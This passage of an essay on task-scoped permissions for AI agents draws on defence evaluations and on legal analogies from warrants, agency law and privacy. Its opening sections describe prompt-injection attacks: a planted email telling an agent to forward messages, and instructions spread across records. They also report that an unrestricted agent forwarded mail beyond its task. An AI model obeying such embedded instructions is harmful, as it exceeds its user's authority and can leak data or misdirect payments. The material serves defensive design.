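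Conseca's tests show why the policy should depend on the task. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email with instructions to forward messages about urgent security problems. Forwarding them would be appropriate if the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, but not if the user only wanted emails sorted into categories. Conseca allowed forwarding in the first case and denied it for every other task. An unrestricted agent forwarded the messages even when it should not have.

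The agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 test tasks with Conseca and 14.0 with no restrictions. It completed none under a fixed policy that banned every change, because all the tasks involved writing something. It completed 12.2 under a looser fixed policy that banned only deletion, but that policy did not stop the inappropriate forwarding. These are small tests with an early model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on tasks the researchers made up. Tsai and Bagdasarian also note that Conseca checks actions one at a time, so it could approve each message in a flood of emails.

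A model that sees only trusted information cannot foresee every step, so ToolFence uses a second model to review steps that the original policy left out. Li and colleagues tested both this review and the checks on the details of calls, using Llama 3.3 70B as the agent and attacks from Agent Security Bench. Removing the second model lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8% but hardly changed the share of successful attacks, which went from 5.1% to 4.8%. Removing the checks on call details raised successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%, so those checks provided much of the security.

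Attackers can also exploit the ability to add permissions. In tests where they spread instructions across several records, so that a harmful step looked like a necessary part of the job, 29.4% of attacks on an agent running Qwen3-max succeeded despite the defence, compared with 76.3% without one. Li and colleagues report that the review can approve overly broad permissions when an attack is closely integrated into the task. Limiting an agent to whatever the task requires is safe only if an attacker cannot influence what the task appears to require.

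Zhu and Wang's gateway addresses part of this problem by placing the task's policy inside a wider fixed policy. A mistaken task policy can give the agent more permission than the current request needs, but never more than the organisation has already allowed. They tested the complete system with three open-weight models. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the gateway accepted 40 drafts of actions that went beyond the request, though it carried none of them out. In 24 of the 40, the agent had proposed a larger amount than the user requested, and the limits in the task's policy were missing or weak.

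With the gateway, none of the 108 ordinary trials completed the task without human review, and 36 produced a draft for someone to approve. Most of the others failed because the model produced a malformed call. When Zhu and Wang reanalysed the results using stricter limits, all 40 unsafe drafts disappeared, but useful drafts fell from 36 to 15.

In a separate test, the models identified the general type of action in 73% to 85% of requests, but the exact resources in only 18% to 58%. PAuth's translations were much more accurate, but the results are not directly comparable because Sharma and colleagues used different models, reworded vague tasks and had a model try again when its program broke the rules of their small programming language. Both sets of results suggest that models can recognise the kind of task someone wants more easily than they can set its exact limits, unless the request states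 those limits.

### Is this only a finer tool permission?

A supporter of tool-scoped permissions could reply that RFC 9396 and Progent already let a permission specify an amount and a recipient, so an activity-scoped permission is a tool-scoped permission with more detail.

Sharma and colleagues answer that whoever writes such a permission must know the details in advance, and many values emerge only during the task. If the task is to pay a quarter of the Citi balance, nobody can enter the amount until Citi reports the balance. A $500 ceiling would not solve this, because the agent could pay $499 when the task called for $100. The user could approve the payment once the amount was known, but Sharma and colleagues expect people who get many such requests to turn on automatic approval.

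PAuth offers a good alternative to permissions with fixed values. Its permission contains a formula where a fixed-value permission would need a number, and a signed envelope proves which number to put into the formula. The tool-based approach could borrow both features, but it would then have to get the formula from the user's task.

The answer is weaker against Progent. Sharma and colleagues group it with systems whose policies are written in advance, regardless of the task, but Progent's automatic mode bases its rules on the user's request. After the agent read the $400 balance, Progent could narrow its rule to a payment of exactly $100. PAuth would still give the bank stronger evidence, because the bank could verify Citi's signature and do the division itself instead of relying on a model to revise the rule correctly.

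The point about computed values is weak for Harrow Print. The employee knows all three amounts before the assistant starts, so three entries under RFC 9396 would block the same wrong amounts and recipients as an activity-scoped permission. The only remaining difference is that the activity-scoped permission can also depend on what has already happened in the task.

ToolFence provides some evidence for limiting agents by activity. Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorised proposals and added checks one at a time. Checking the tool stopped 31, and checking the source of the details stopped another 23. Checking that the task had reached the right stage stopped 113 more, and limiting the number of uses stopped a further 113. The remaining five came from a single task in which the user's own request contained the attacker's account number. All 227 legitimate proposals passed every check.

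These counts show that a call can have the right tool, recipient and amount and still be wrong, though not how common such errors are, because the researchers deliberately added calls that were repeated or made at the wrong stage. The assistant might pay Harrow Print before checking that the company is trading, or pay the £1,200 invoice twice. A bank could add rules against both errors to its payment tool, but it would then be tracking the task, even if it still called the result a tool permission, because it would have to know whether the check was complete and which invoices the assistant had already paid.

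## What search warrants and powers of attorney show about describing an activity

A permission tied to a task is only as precise as the description of the task, and someone other than the writer has to apply it. Search warrants work the same way, since a judge approves a written description of what officers may look for and the officers then search without the judge. A power of attorney, a document in which one person authorises another to act for them, is closer to the employee's position because the person granting the authority does so willingly.

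### General warrants and the particularity rule

The Fourth Amendment allows a warrant only on probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that a crime has occurred or is under way. The warrant must also particularly describe "the place to be searched, and the persons or things to be seized".

These words were a response to general warrants, which left out the details. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court recalled that customs officials in the American colonies had blanket authority to search for goods imported in breach of the Crown's tax laws. In England, government agents broke into the house of a man named Entick, forced open his locked desks and boxes, and took charts and pamphlets. According to *The Constitution of the United States of America*, an annotated edition, the court that heard his lawsuit called the warrant subversive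 "of all the comforts of society".

Telling the office assistant to "sort out our suppliers" and giving it every company log-in would be like issuing a general warrant. A list of tools is an improvement, but it mostly specifies where the assistant may look. Permission to read the accounts mailbox, for example, doesn't specify what it should look for. The constitutional particularity rule requires a warrant to specify both, whereas under the computer-crime statute in *Van Buren*, only the place mattered.

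### Andresen: "and anything else related"

People who write permissions can't foresee everything, so they add a catch-all. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Andresen v. Maryland* (1976) concerned a lawyer who handled property sales. He had told the buyer of a plot called Lot 13T that it had no liens (creditors' claims on a property), though he knew of two. Investigators got warrants to search his law office and the office of a company he owned. The warrants listed documents about Lot 13T, "together with other fruits, instrumentalities and evidence of crime at this (time) unknown".

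The majority read the last phrase with the rest of the sentence and limited it to evidence of the fraud involving Lot 13T, though on its own the phrase would cover evidence of any crime. They also allowed the seizure of papers about another lot in the same subdivision, under the same liens, because those papers could help show that Andresen meant to deceive the buyer of Lot 13T. Justice Brennan dissented and called the warrants "impermissibly general".

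Under the corresponding rule for agents, "and anything else needed" covers only steps that serve the named task. If the employee adds those words to the Harrow Print instruction, the assistant may ask the printer for a missing invoice number, but not pay the April invoice or negotiate a discount for next year.

A judge's narrow reading after the search did not stop the investigators from taking too much, though. They took 52 items from the company's office. The state later returned 45 and the trial court excluded six more, which left one file. Of the 28 items taken from the law office, 17 remained after the same process. Taking too much is tolerable with papers, because the state can return them, but a catch-all is a poor way to authorise payments, which are harder to recover.

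### Groh: the limits belong in the grant

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Groh v. Ramirez* (2004) concerned a warrant to search a ranch in Montana. Jeff Groh, a federal firearms agent, listed automatic weapons, grenades, launchers and related receipts in his application. But on the warrant form, he described the family's two-storey blue house in the space for the things to be seized. A magistrate signed the warrant. The officers found no illegal weapons, and they left the family a copy of the warrant but not the application, which was under seal.

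The justices held the search unconstitutional. Groh argued that he had stayed within the limits in his application. The majority replied that he had imposed this restraint himself, and that nobody could tell from the warrant whether the magistrate had approved every item he had asked for. The magistrate might have accepted the search for weapons but not a search through the family's files for receipts. A warrant that specifies what officers may search for also shows the people whose property is being searched the limits of the officers' power.

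Groh's mistake is easy to repeat in software. The employee's conversation with the assistant may mention three invoices and a ceiling of £4,800, while the token that reaches the bank carries only the scope "payments.create". The conversation is like the sealed application. The bank has no limit to enforce and relies on the assistant to pay the right amounts.

The majority noted that most federal appeals courts let a warrant incorporate another document if the warrant refers to it in suitable words and the document accompanies it. PAuth's signed task text works in a similar way for an agent, since it goes to every server involved. The justices also voted five to four to deny Groh immunity from the family's lawsuit, partly because he had prepared the defective form himself and so could not argue that he had relied on the magistrate's assurance. Similarly, when a model drafts the grant and a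 user clicks "approve", the click is weak evidence that the user meant to allow everything in the draft.

### Berger: permission to keep watching

Some tasks continue over time. If an employee asks the assistant to watch the mailbox until Harrow Print sends a corrected invoice, the assistant will also read whatever else arrives in the meantime. The same problem arose in *Berger* with a hidden microphone.

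A bar owner had complained that officials at New York's liquor authority wanted bribes. A state judge allowed investigators to put a recording device in a lawyer's office for 60 days, and leads from those recordings produced a second 60-day order for another man's office. After about two weeks of listening there, they uncovered a conspiracy in which Ralph Berger was a go-between. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the New York law behind the orders was too broad. Its main defects were these:

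- An order had to name the person under surveillance, but not a particular crime or the conversations that investigators wanted to hear.
- A single showing of grounds supported two months of continuous listening, which the majority treated as a series of separate searches.
- A judge could extend the order "in the public interest", without fresh evidence.
- Listening did not have to stop once investigators had the conversation they were after.
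- Investigators did not have to report back to the judge on what they had recorded.

The majority contrasted this law with an earlier case in which two judges had approved a recording of one witness's meeting with a lawyer. The officer could not use that order as "a passkey to further search" and had to obtain a new order on new grounds before recording again.

The assistant's permission to watch the mailbox would need the same parts. It should describe the message the assistant is waiting for, perhaps by sender and invoice number, and expire on Friday or when the corrected invoice arrives, whichever comes first. An extension should require the employee to confirm that the invoice is still outstanding, and the assistant should report which messages it opened. A refresh token resembles the New York extensions because it continues access without a new decision.

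### Dalia: the object and the means

AI agents choose their own route to a goal, so the most useful warrant case for designers is one in which officers did the same. In 1973 the FBI was investigating Larry Dalia, a New Jersey businessman later convicted over a stolen lorry-load of fabric worth $250,000. A federal judge authorised FBI agents to intercept conversations in his office about the conspiracy. The order described the office, including its dimensions (about 15 by 18 feet), and set a limit of 20 days, but it did not specify how the agents would get a microphone inside. They pried open a window at midnight, spent three hours in the building and hid the device in the ceiling.

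In *Dalia v. United States* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction, rejecting Dalia's argument that the order had to authorise the break-in expressly. The majority said that the Constitution requires a neutral judge, probable cause and a particular description, but not a statement of how officers will carry out the search. Those details are "generally left to the discretion of the executing officers", and a court can review afterwards whether they acted reasonably.

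An activity-scoped permission relies on this separation between object and means. The order in *Dalia* specified certain conversations, in one room, about listed crimes, and left the means open. A grant for Harrow Print can likewise specify the three payments and leave the assistant free to check the supplier through a web search, a company register or a recent letter. If the grant had to list every tool call in advance, the assistant would have to stop each time its plan changed.

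Designers have to sort operations into objects and means to apply the distinction. Paying £1,650 is part of what the employee asked for, so the description should include the recipient and amount. Looking up the company is only a means to that payment, so the description can leave the choice of register open. A tool list doesn't show this difference, because "bank" and "web search" appear in it as entries of the same kind.

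The discretion in *Dalia* was also limited. The majority thought almost all bugging would be impossible without secret entry, so Congress must have expected secret entry when it authorised bugging. The government agents went in only twice, to install the device and to remove it, and a trial judge then heard evidence about how they had done it. An AI agent that uses an unlisted means should be able to meet similar conditions: the task ordinarily calls for that means, the agent used it no more than necessary, and it left a log that somebody can review.

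### Some means need limits of their own

Four justices dissented on the break-in. Brennan, joined on this point by Stewart, thought breaking into an office was intrusive enough to count as a separate search. Agents can sometimes plant a microphone without breaking in, so he thought requiring a judge to approve the entry might prevent an unnecessary one. He added that the break-in was easy to foresee and the agents could have asked for approval. Stevens, joined by Brennan and Marshall, argued that Congress had regulated nearly every other aspect of surveillance in detail in the wiretap statute. He would not read its silence on break-ins as permission for what would otherwise be a crime under state law.

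The majority thought that spelling out what a bugging order plainly implied would be "empty formalism". But they agreed that asking for express permission was the better practice, and by then the Justice Department had told its officers to do so. Brennan has the better argument for software, because an assistant that expects to need an intrusive step can ask about it in the same message that presents the rest of the grant, whereas asking a judge takes time.

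As Kerr notes in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), the justices held in *Winston v. Lee* (1985) that forcing a suspect to undergo surgery to recover evidence can be unreasonable even with a warrant. A grant for an agent can similarly include a short list of means that the task never implies permission to use, however useful they might be. For the office assistant, the list might include logging in as another employee, posing as a customer to get information from Harrow Print, and switching off a security check. The list is a tool limit inside an activity-scoped permission, and the dissents in *Dalia* are a good argument for having one.

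### When the search has to open everything

A warrant for a stolen television does not let officers look inside an envelope, because a television could not be there. Digital searches lack this limit because an incriminating spreadsheet can sit in a folder called "Holiday photos", so investigators usually take or copy the whole device and search it later. Granick (2023), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes this as overseizure followed by technology-assisted queries, and warns that such searches could become modern general warrants. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone, but Gershowitz, in *The Post-Riley Search Warrant*, found that many courts then issued warrants for the entire phone with little or no guidance on what police could search.

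An assistant looking for three invoices has the same difficulty. It may have to open messages to find out whether they are relevant, and may read about a colleague's illness or a planned redundancy in the process. Several legal rules address what a searcher may do with such material.

Under the plain view doctrine, officers who are lawfully in a place may seize an item they were not looking for if they can see at once that it is evidence of a crime, but they may not search further to find out whether it is. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), police who had entered a flat after a shooting noticed expensive stereo equipment, and one moved a turntable to read its serial number. Moving it was a new search, which needed its own probable cause.

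The plain view doctrine fits written material badly because people have to read a document to learn what it contains. One U.S. Supreme Court justice objected when a lower court let officers read personal letters under the doctrine, and wrote that this extension raised "extraordinarily important questions". On a computer, plain view could cover every file an investigator opens.

Plain view is too generous as a default rule for agents, because it would let the assistant act on anything it reads while doing its job. Under a narrower, more useful version, the assistant may tell the employee if it comes across an obvious sign of fraud, but it may not open more messages to investigate.

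**Minimisation.** The federal wiretap statute of 1968 instead restricts collection. Every order must require officers to minimise the interception of communications outside its purpose, and no order may last more than 30 days. In Dalia's case the judge also required regular progress reports. Officers who overhear evidence of a different crime need a judge's approval before they can testify about it.

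The equivalent rule for an agent is to fetch as little as possible and to ask before using what it finds for another purpose. An officer can stop listening when a call turns to family news, but a language model cannot avoid processing a message once the software has put it into the model's input, so the mail tool has to do the minimising. It could search for Harrow Print's address and the three invoice numbers, return only senders and subject lines, and release the full text of a message only when these match.

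**Use restrictions.** *Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence* (Kerr, 2015) proposes limiting how officers use the irrelevant files that digital searches expose. Officers could seize the whole device and look through all the data, because they have no other way to find everything the warrant describes. But they ordinarily could not use non-responsive data, meaning files outside the warrant's description, except in emergencies. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Oregon's highest court adopted a version of this rule in *State v. Mansor* (2018). The court barred the state from using information from a computer search unless the warrant authorised a search for that information or an exception applied.

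An assistant under this rule could read the message about redundancies while looking for an invoice, but it could not mention the message in its summary, save it for later tasks or pass it to another agent. If the message showed that somebody was about to empty the company's account, the emergency exception would let the assistant report it.

But the word "use" needs a definition. Simple Justice's *Seize It All And Let God Sort It Out Later* (2015) pointed out that Kerr's restriction might only keep the data out of court, or might also stop officers from using it to start new investigations. The question is harder for language models, because anything in a model's input may influence its next step. Telling the model to ignore the redundancies does not guarantee that it will. A stricter method is to have one model read the mailbox and pass only the invoice details to another model that plans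 the payments.

Use restrictions can also block useful information. Folberg (2020) argues in *Search Warrants for Digital Speech* that they conflict with the prosecution's duty to search for evidence that helps the accused and hand it over. The assistant might likewise find an old message showing that the company had already paid the £1,200 invoice in cash. The rule should treat that message as responsive because it bears on the task, even though no one listed it.

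Kerr's approach is consistent with *Dalia* because it leaves the method to the searchers and regulates the result. In his 2026 brief in *Chatrie v. United States*, he doubts that judges are allowed to manage a search through several stages of approval. The decision in that case left open whether each stage of the warrant was particular enough. By contrast, *Massive Hard Drives, General Warrants, and the Power of Magistrate Judges*, by Paul Ohm, another law professor, defends judges who limit in advance how police examine a hard drive. A company that runs an agent can use both approaches, with mail software that restricts what the assistant reads and a later check that restricts what it sends.

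### Authority that somebody chose to give

Warrants give officers power over people who have not agreed to the search, whereas agency law, which covers people who act for others, is based on consent. The standard American summary of agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published by the American Law Institute in 2006. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes its definition, under which agency arises when a principal agrees that an agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

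Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the action. This authority includes steps necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. An accounts clerk told to pay Harrow Print may therefore call the printer about a missing reference number, even though nobody mentioned a call. The rule resembles *Dalia*, but the standard is the principal's wishes rather than a court's view of what is reasonable.

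The clerk's belief must also be reasonable "when acting", so the clerk's authority can shrink without anyone revoking it. If the clerk learns on Thursday that Harrow Print has gone out of business, Monday's instruction no longer supports a reasonable belief that the employer wants to pay. An AI agent's grant needs explicit stop conditions to shrink in the same way.

Kolt shows how much this standard leaves to judgment. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform or must respect unstated limits. People answer such questions by relying on shared customs and some fear of the consequences. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

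In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) are more practical. They would use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for engineering that achieves them. To keep agents within their authority, they rely partly on the interfaces through which software requests services from banks and shops. They also find that current computer science has no equivalent of a human agent's duties of loyalty. Using law to set the goals and engineering to meet them is sensible, because the people who design the grant can ask whether the employee would want an action, while the bank's server can only check an account number and an amount.

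### Powers of attorney and their dangerous exceptions

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model law that many American states have adopted, comes closer to a form that software could copy. It divides authority into subjects, such as real property, insurance, taxes, and banks and other financial institutions. A principal can grant authority over banking by initialing one line, because the Act already defines what that authority covers, such as opening and closing accounts and withdrawing money.

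Agent permissions have no standard definitions of this kind because RFC 9396 leaves them to each service. Shared definitions for common office tasks would let an employee choose "pay approved invoices" and get the same limits at every bank.

Under the Act, a general grant of authority does not cover certain actions, including making gifts, creating or changing a trust, changing who inherits an account or receives an insurance payout, and delegating the agent's authority to someone else. The document must expressly allow them. The Act's optional form lists such powers separately, with a warning that they could significantly reduce the principal's property or change who receives it at death. Even when the document expressly allows gifts, the Act limits their size by default.

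Brennan's argument in *Dalia* leads to much the same arrangement, in which permission for a subject covers the ordinary steps but dangerous ones must be listed separately. For an office assistant, the list might include paying a new recipient, changing a supplier's bank details, deleting records, giving outsiders access to files and handing work to another agent. A general instruction to "deal with the March invoices" would not authorize any of these.

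Granting authority by subject alone is too broad for a single task. Authority over "banks and other financial institutions" would let the assistant empty the account, and the law relies on a human agent's duties of loyalty and care to prevent that. But the Act lets a principal write special instructions, and the power ends when its purpose is accomplished. A document limited to the sale of one house therefore does not authorize the agent to sell another.

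### Data that outlives the task

A warrant and a power of attorney mainly govern what someone may do. The purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) attaches a limit to personal data itself. An organisation must collect such data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in ways incompatible with them.

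The limit still applies after the work is finished. Suppose the assistant notes the name and mobile number of Harrow Print's bookkeeper while asking about an invoice. If it keeps these details, the original purpose still limits their use, and the company cannot add the bookkeeper to a marketing list just because the assistant has the number.

A rule against "incompatible" purposes allows more than a rule against "different" ones. Under Article 6(4), organisations must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and any safeguards. Using the number next month to query another invoice would probably be allowed. The rule also depends on an honest statement of purpose. European data protection authorities warned in 2013 that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague, and "helping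 with office work" would have the same problem in an agent's grant.

### From legal rule to permission field

The table turns these rules into fields that a grant could contain, using the Harrow Print task.

| Legal rule | Field in the grant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Particular description (Fourth Amendment) | Object | Three invoices by number, with payee and amounts |
| Catch-all read in context (*Andresen*) | Related steps | May ask Harrow Print about these invoices; no other payments |
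| Limits in the warrant itself (*Groh*) | Enforceable terms | The bank receives the payee, amounts and ceiling with the token |
| Time limit, end and report (*Berger*) | Expiry, completion, renewal and log | Ends on Friday or when the summary goes out, whichever comes first |
| Means left open (*Dalia*) | Permitted discretion | Any ordinary public source on whether the supplier is trading |
| Express grant for dangerous powers (Uniform Power of Attorney Act; Brennan in *Dalia*) | Separate approvals | New payee, changed bank details, deletion, delegation |
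| Minimisation (wiretap statute) | Reading limits | Match sender and invoice number before opening a message |
| Use restriction (Kerr) | Unrelated material | Do not repeat, store or forward it, except to report an emergency |
| Reasonable belief at the time of acting (Restatement) | Stop conditions | Make no payment if the supplier has ceased trading |
| Purpose limitation (GDPR) | Purpose and deletion date for stored data | Keep the bookkeeper's number only for invoice queries |

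### Where the comparison breaks down

The particularity requirement protects people from the state. The Ramirez family could not refuse the search, so the Constitution limited it for them. An employee who gives an assistant too much authority does so voluntarily, and a company may reasonably accept a vague grant to save time. *Groh* therefore does not imply that every loosely worded instruction to an agent is invalid.

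However, consent covers only the person who gives it. Neither the colleague whose illness the assistant reads about nor Harrow Print's bookkeeper has approved anything. They are more like callers on a tapped line, and the rules on minimisation and use suit them better than the rules that protect the principal.

The approvers also differ, because a magistrate is supposed to be neutral and to demand reasons, while the employee wants the invoices paid quickly and nobody argues for a narrower grant. Even so, the magistrate in *Groh* signed a form that listed a house as the thing to be seized, so formal approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the terms.

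The remedies also differ. A court can exclude papers that officers took outside a warrant, as the trial judge did in *Andresen*, and the law tolerates discretion largely because of that later review. If the assistant sends £1,900 to a thief, a review on Monday may show that the payment was unauthorised without recovering the money. Designers can therefore follow *Dalia* most safely for reversible steps, and should require an exact description or a separate approval for the rest.

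## The case for limiting combined information: the mosaic theory in law

An agent can follow an exact description of its task and still learn something nobody meant it to learn. The office assistant's search for Harrow Print's invoices, for example, could show that the company is running short of cash, even though the employee would have approved every step.

American lawyers have argued for decades about whether a rule should judge such steps one at a time or by their total, as the mosaic theory proposes. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) gives the example of police who might need a warrant to track a car for three months but not for three minutes. Supporters of judging the total point out that scattered facts used to stay separate because combining them took work, and that computers have removed most of that work.

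### Secrets and criminal records

The mosaic theory began as an argument for keeping government records secret. David Pozen, a law professor, examined it in a 2005 article, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. The Act lets anyone request federal records, with exceptions. Officials who wanted to withhold a harmless-looking record argued that an enemy could combine it with others. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the Justice Department refused to name the people it had detained, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2003. A single name might reveal little, but a terrorist group could compare a full list with its own membership and work out how far the investigation had got.

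Pozen worried that officials could abuse the mosaic theory. They can claim that almost any record would help an enemy who combined it with other information, and a court can hardly test that claim because outsiders rarely know what the enemy already has. A vague aggregate limit on an agent has the same weakness, because any message might be combined with other information.

In 1989 the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a private person's record in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for a man's rap sheet, a list of his arrests and convictions. Much of that information was already public but scattered among courthouses, archives and police stations. The Court let the FBI refuse because releasing the entries in one computerised summary would invade the man's privacy, which the difficulty of finding them had protected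 until then.

### Twenty-eight days of driving

*The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) describes how this reasoning moved from public records to police surveillance. Investigators suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner in Washington, D.C., of running a cocaine ring. They attached a GPS device to the Jeep he drove and recorded its location for 28 days, collecting more than 2,000 pages of data. They had a warrant, but they installed the device a day after the warrant's deadline and outside the area the warrant covered.

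An older decision, *United States v. Knotts* (1983), seemed to make the warrant unnecessary. In that case, police had followed a car with a radio beeper, and the justices held that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads. On that view, none of the 28 days of readings was a search.

In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the 28 days of tracking, taken together, were a search. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that a stranger might see one of Jones's journeys, but the chance of seeing them all was "essentially nil". The full record also showed what Jones did repeatedly, what he never did, and in what order he did things. In Ginsburg's example, one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby supply shop a few weeks later suggests that she is pregnant.

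This is the best argument for judging the information as a whole. Checking each journey separately will always miss repetition, absence and order, because no single journey has these properties. Checking each document the assistant reads separately has the same flaw. If a supplier sends a run of payment reminders and then stops offering credit, that sequence reveals more than any one of the reminders.

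The justices upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but the majority relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device to the car. Five justices looked beyond the trespass, in two separate opinions. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, argued that people do not expect the police to track a car so closely for so long in an ordinary investigation. He thought four weeks was "surely" too long but did not set a limit. Justice Sotomayor would have asked whether people expect the government to collect and combine records of their movements so that it can learn their politics, religion and sexual habits "more or less at will".

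### Phone records and a city seen from the air

A Supreme Court majority adopted much of this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) recounts in detail. Investigators had obtained records of the phone masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to around the time of several robberies. The records located him an average of 101 times a day, though only to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The majority held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy "in the whole of their physical movements". A phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, and the phone company's records let the police trace anyone's past movements. The majority did not decide whether obtaining fewer than seven days of records would also be a search.

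*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) concerned less revealing fragments. Planes photographed most of Baltimore for many hours a day. Each person appeared only as a dot, and the planes did not fly at night, so the police could not follow anyone from one day to the next. A federal appeals court still held that using the images to track people was a search. People follow habits, and a dot that leaves the same house every morning is probably someone who lives there. The police could also compare the tracks with records from street cameras and number-plate readers.

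The Baltimore case most closely resembles the problem with agents. People appeared in the photographs only as dots, so checking each image for personal details would have turned up nothing to protect. They were identified by combining several sources, as an agent does when it searches mail, files and the web to answer one question.

### Kerr's questions

In a 2012 article, Kerr urges courts to reject the mosaic theory. Judges traditionally take what he calls a sequential approach, in which they decide separately whether each police step was a search. Combining the results of steps that were not searches used to count as good police work, because detectives gather the grounds for a warrant that way.

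This is a fair warning for designers. The assistant has to combine information to match an invoice with a supplier and a payment, so a rule against all combining would stop it from working. An aggregate limit therefore has to specify which combinations to restrict.

Kerr's main objection is that nobody had explained how to apply the theory. The table gives some of his questions and what they might mean for the office assistant. Several of his examples assume, for the sake of argument, that seven days of tracking is a search.

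| Question | Kerr's example | For the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Which stage counts? | The police collect a great deal of data but never combine or analyse it | Does the limit apply to what it reads, what it works out or what it sends? |
| Over what period? | A GPS device records for one hour a day over 28 days: is that 28 days or 28 hours? | Does the count restart with each task, or only when the assistant's notes are deleted? |
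| What goes into the total? | GPS data, phone records, cameras and credit card statements | Do web searches count together with messages it has read? |
| Grouped by whom? | State police track a suspect for five days, then federal agents do so for five more | Does a second agent get its own allowance? |
| With what remedy? | The police track someone for ten days: does a court exclude all ten or only the last three? | Does the company delete everything the assistant has gathered, or only block its next step? |

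Equal periods of tracking can also reveal very different amounts. A week of GPS data reveals little about someone who rarely drives and a lot about someone who drives for hours every day. Similarly, a limit of 50 messages would be generous for newsletters but far too loose for messages from the company's bank.

Surveillance can also involve several people. In one case Kerr discusses, three suspected heroin traffickers shared three cars, which investigators had tracked for different lengths of time. A court applying the mosaic theory would have to decide which of the suspects had been tracked long enough for the surveillance to count as a search. A warrant for such surveillance would also be hard to write, because the particularity rule requires a warrant to describe a place.

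Kerr gives further reasons for courts not to adopt the theory. By the time they had answered his questions, the technology would probably be obsolete. Most people know little about police methods and may get their ideas from television, so a test based on their expectations would be unreliable. Legislatures, which can write more detailed rules, might do nothing if they thought the courts had dealt with the problem. He prefers that courts classify each surveillance technique as either always a search or never a search.

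In *Making the Most of US v Jones in a Surveillance Society*, Slobogin (2012) proposed a statute instead. As Kerr describes it, the statute would apply different legal standards to surveillance of different lengths, with dividing lines such as 20 minutes or 48 hours. Kerr points out that this is legislation and does not explain how judges should apply the Constitution.

That distinction makes Kerr's critique apply less strongly to a company that runs an agent. A judge has to justify a limit with a principle, but the company, like a legislature, can choose a limit of 50 messages because it seems to work and change it next month. The company still has to answer Kerr's questions before the agent starts, because the software that enforces the limit has to be programmed with what to count and when to reset the count.

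### Chatrie: two hours of location data

On 20 May 2019, a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left with $195,000. He had appeared to be talking on a mobile phone as he approached, but the police could not identify him. They turned to Google, whose Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. More than 500 million people had switched the service on. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to find the phones that were in a particular area at a particular time. It worked in three steps:

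1. Google provided anonymous data on every phone it had recorded within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. It found 19 users.
2. The police chose nine of them. Google provided two hours of their movements, including places outside the circle, still without names.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential district immediately afterwards.

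The trial judge found the warrant unconstitutional but allowed the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith. On appeal, a panel of judges held that there had been no search, since Chatrie had voluntarily given Google the two hours of data. The full appeals court then split seven to seven on that question.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that obtaining the data was a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices. Justice Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property, and three justices dissented.

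The government argued that two hours of movements reveal too little about a person to need protection. This argument uses the mosaic theory against privacy, since a rule that protects only large collections of data leaves small ones unprotected. The majority replied that even one trip, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer, can be private. The police could also find out who attended a political rally by choosing the right hour and place.

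The majority then rejected the idea that protection begins only when an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens someone's front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Court's best-known wiretap case, involved only 18 minutes of recordings. And when the police can choose any two hours from a database of all a person's movements, the two-hour limit does little to restrict their power.

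In footnote 9, the majority asked how a minimum period for requiring a warrant would work in practice. It asked whether police who could have six hours of data without a warrant could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and whether state and federal officers investigating the same crime would get twice as much. Kerr had raised both problems in 2012, and neither had an obvious answer by 2026. Both also apply to an agent that can make many small requests or hand part of a job to another agent.

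The government conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search, but said Chatrie had not gone home. The majority answered that officers cannot know in advance what surveillance will reveal, so whether it counts as a search cannot depend on the result. The second step had shown people visiting private homes, a school and a hospital.

The same principle should apply to an agent. If the assistant reads a colleague's mailbox without permission and finds only meeting reminders, it has still exceeded its grant. The permission check has to come before the assistant opens the mailbox, and it has to be based on what the mailbox might contain.

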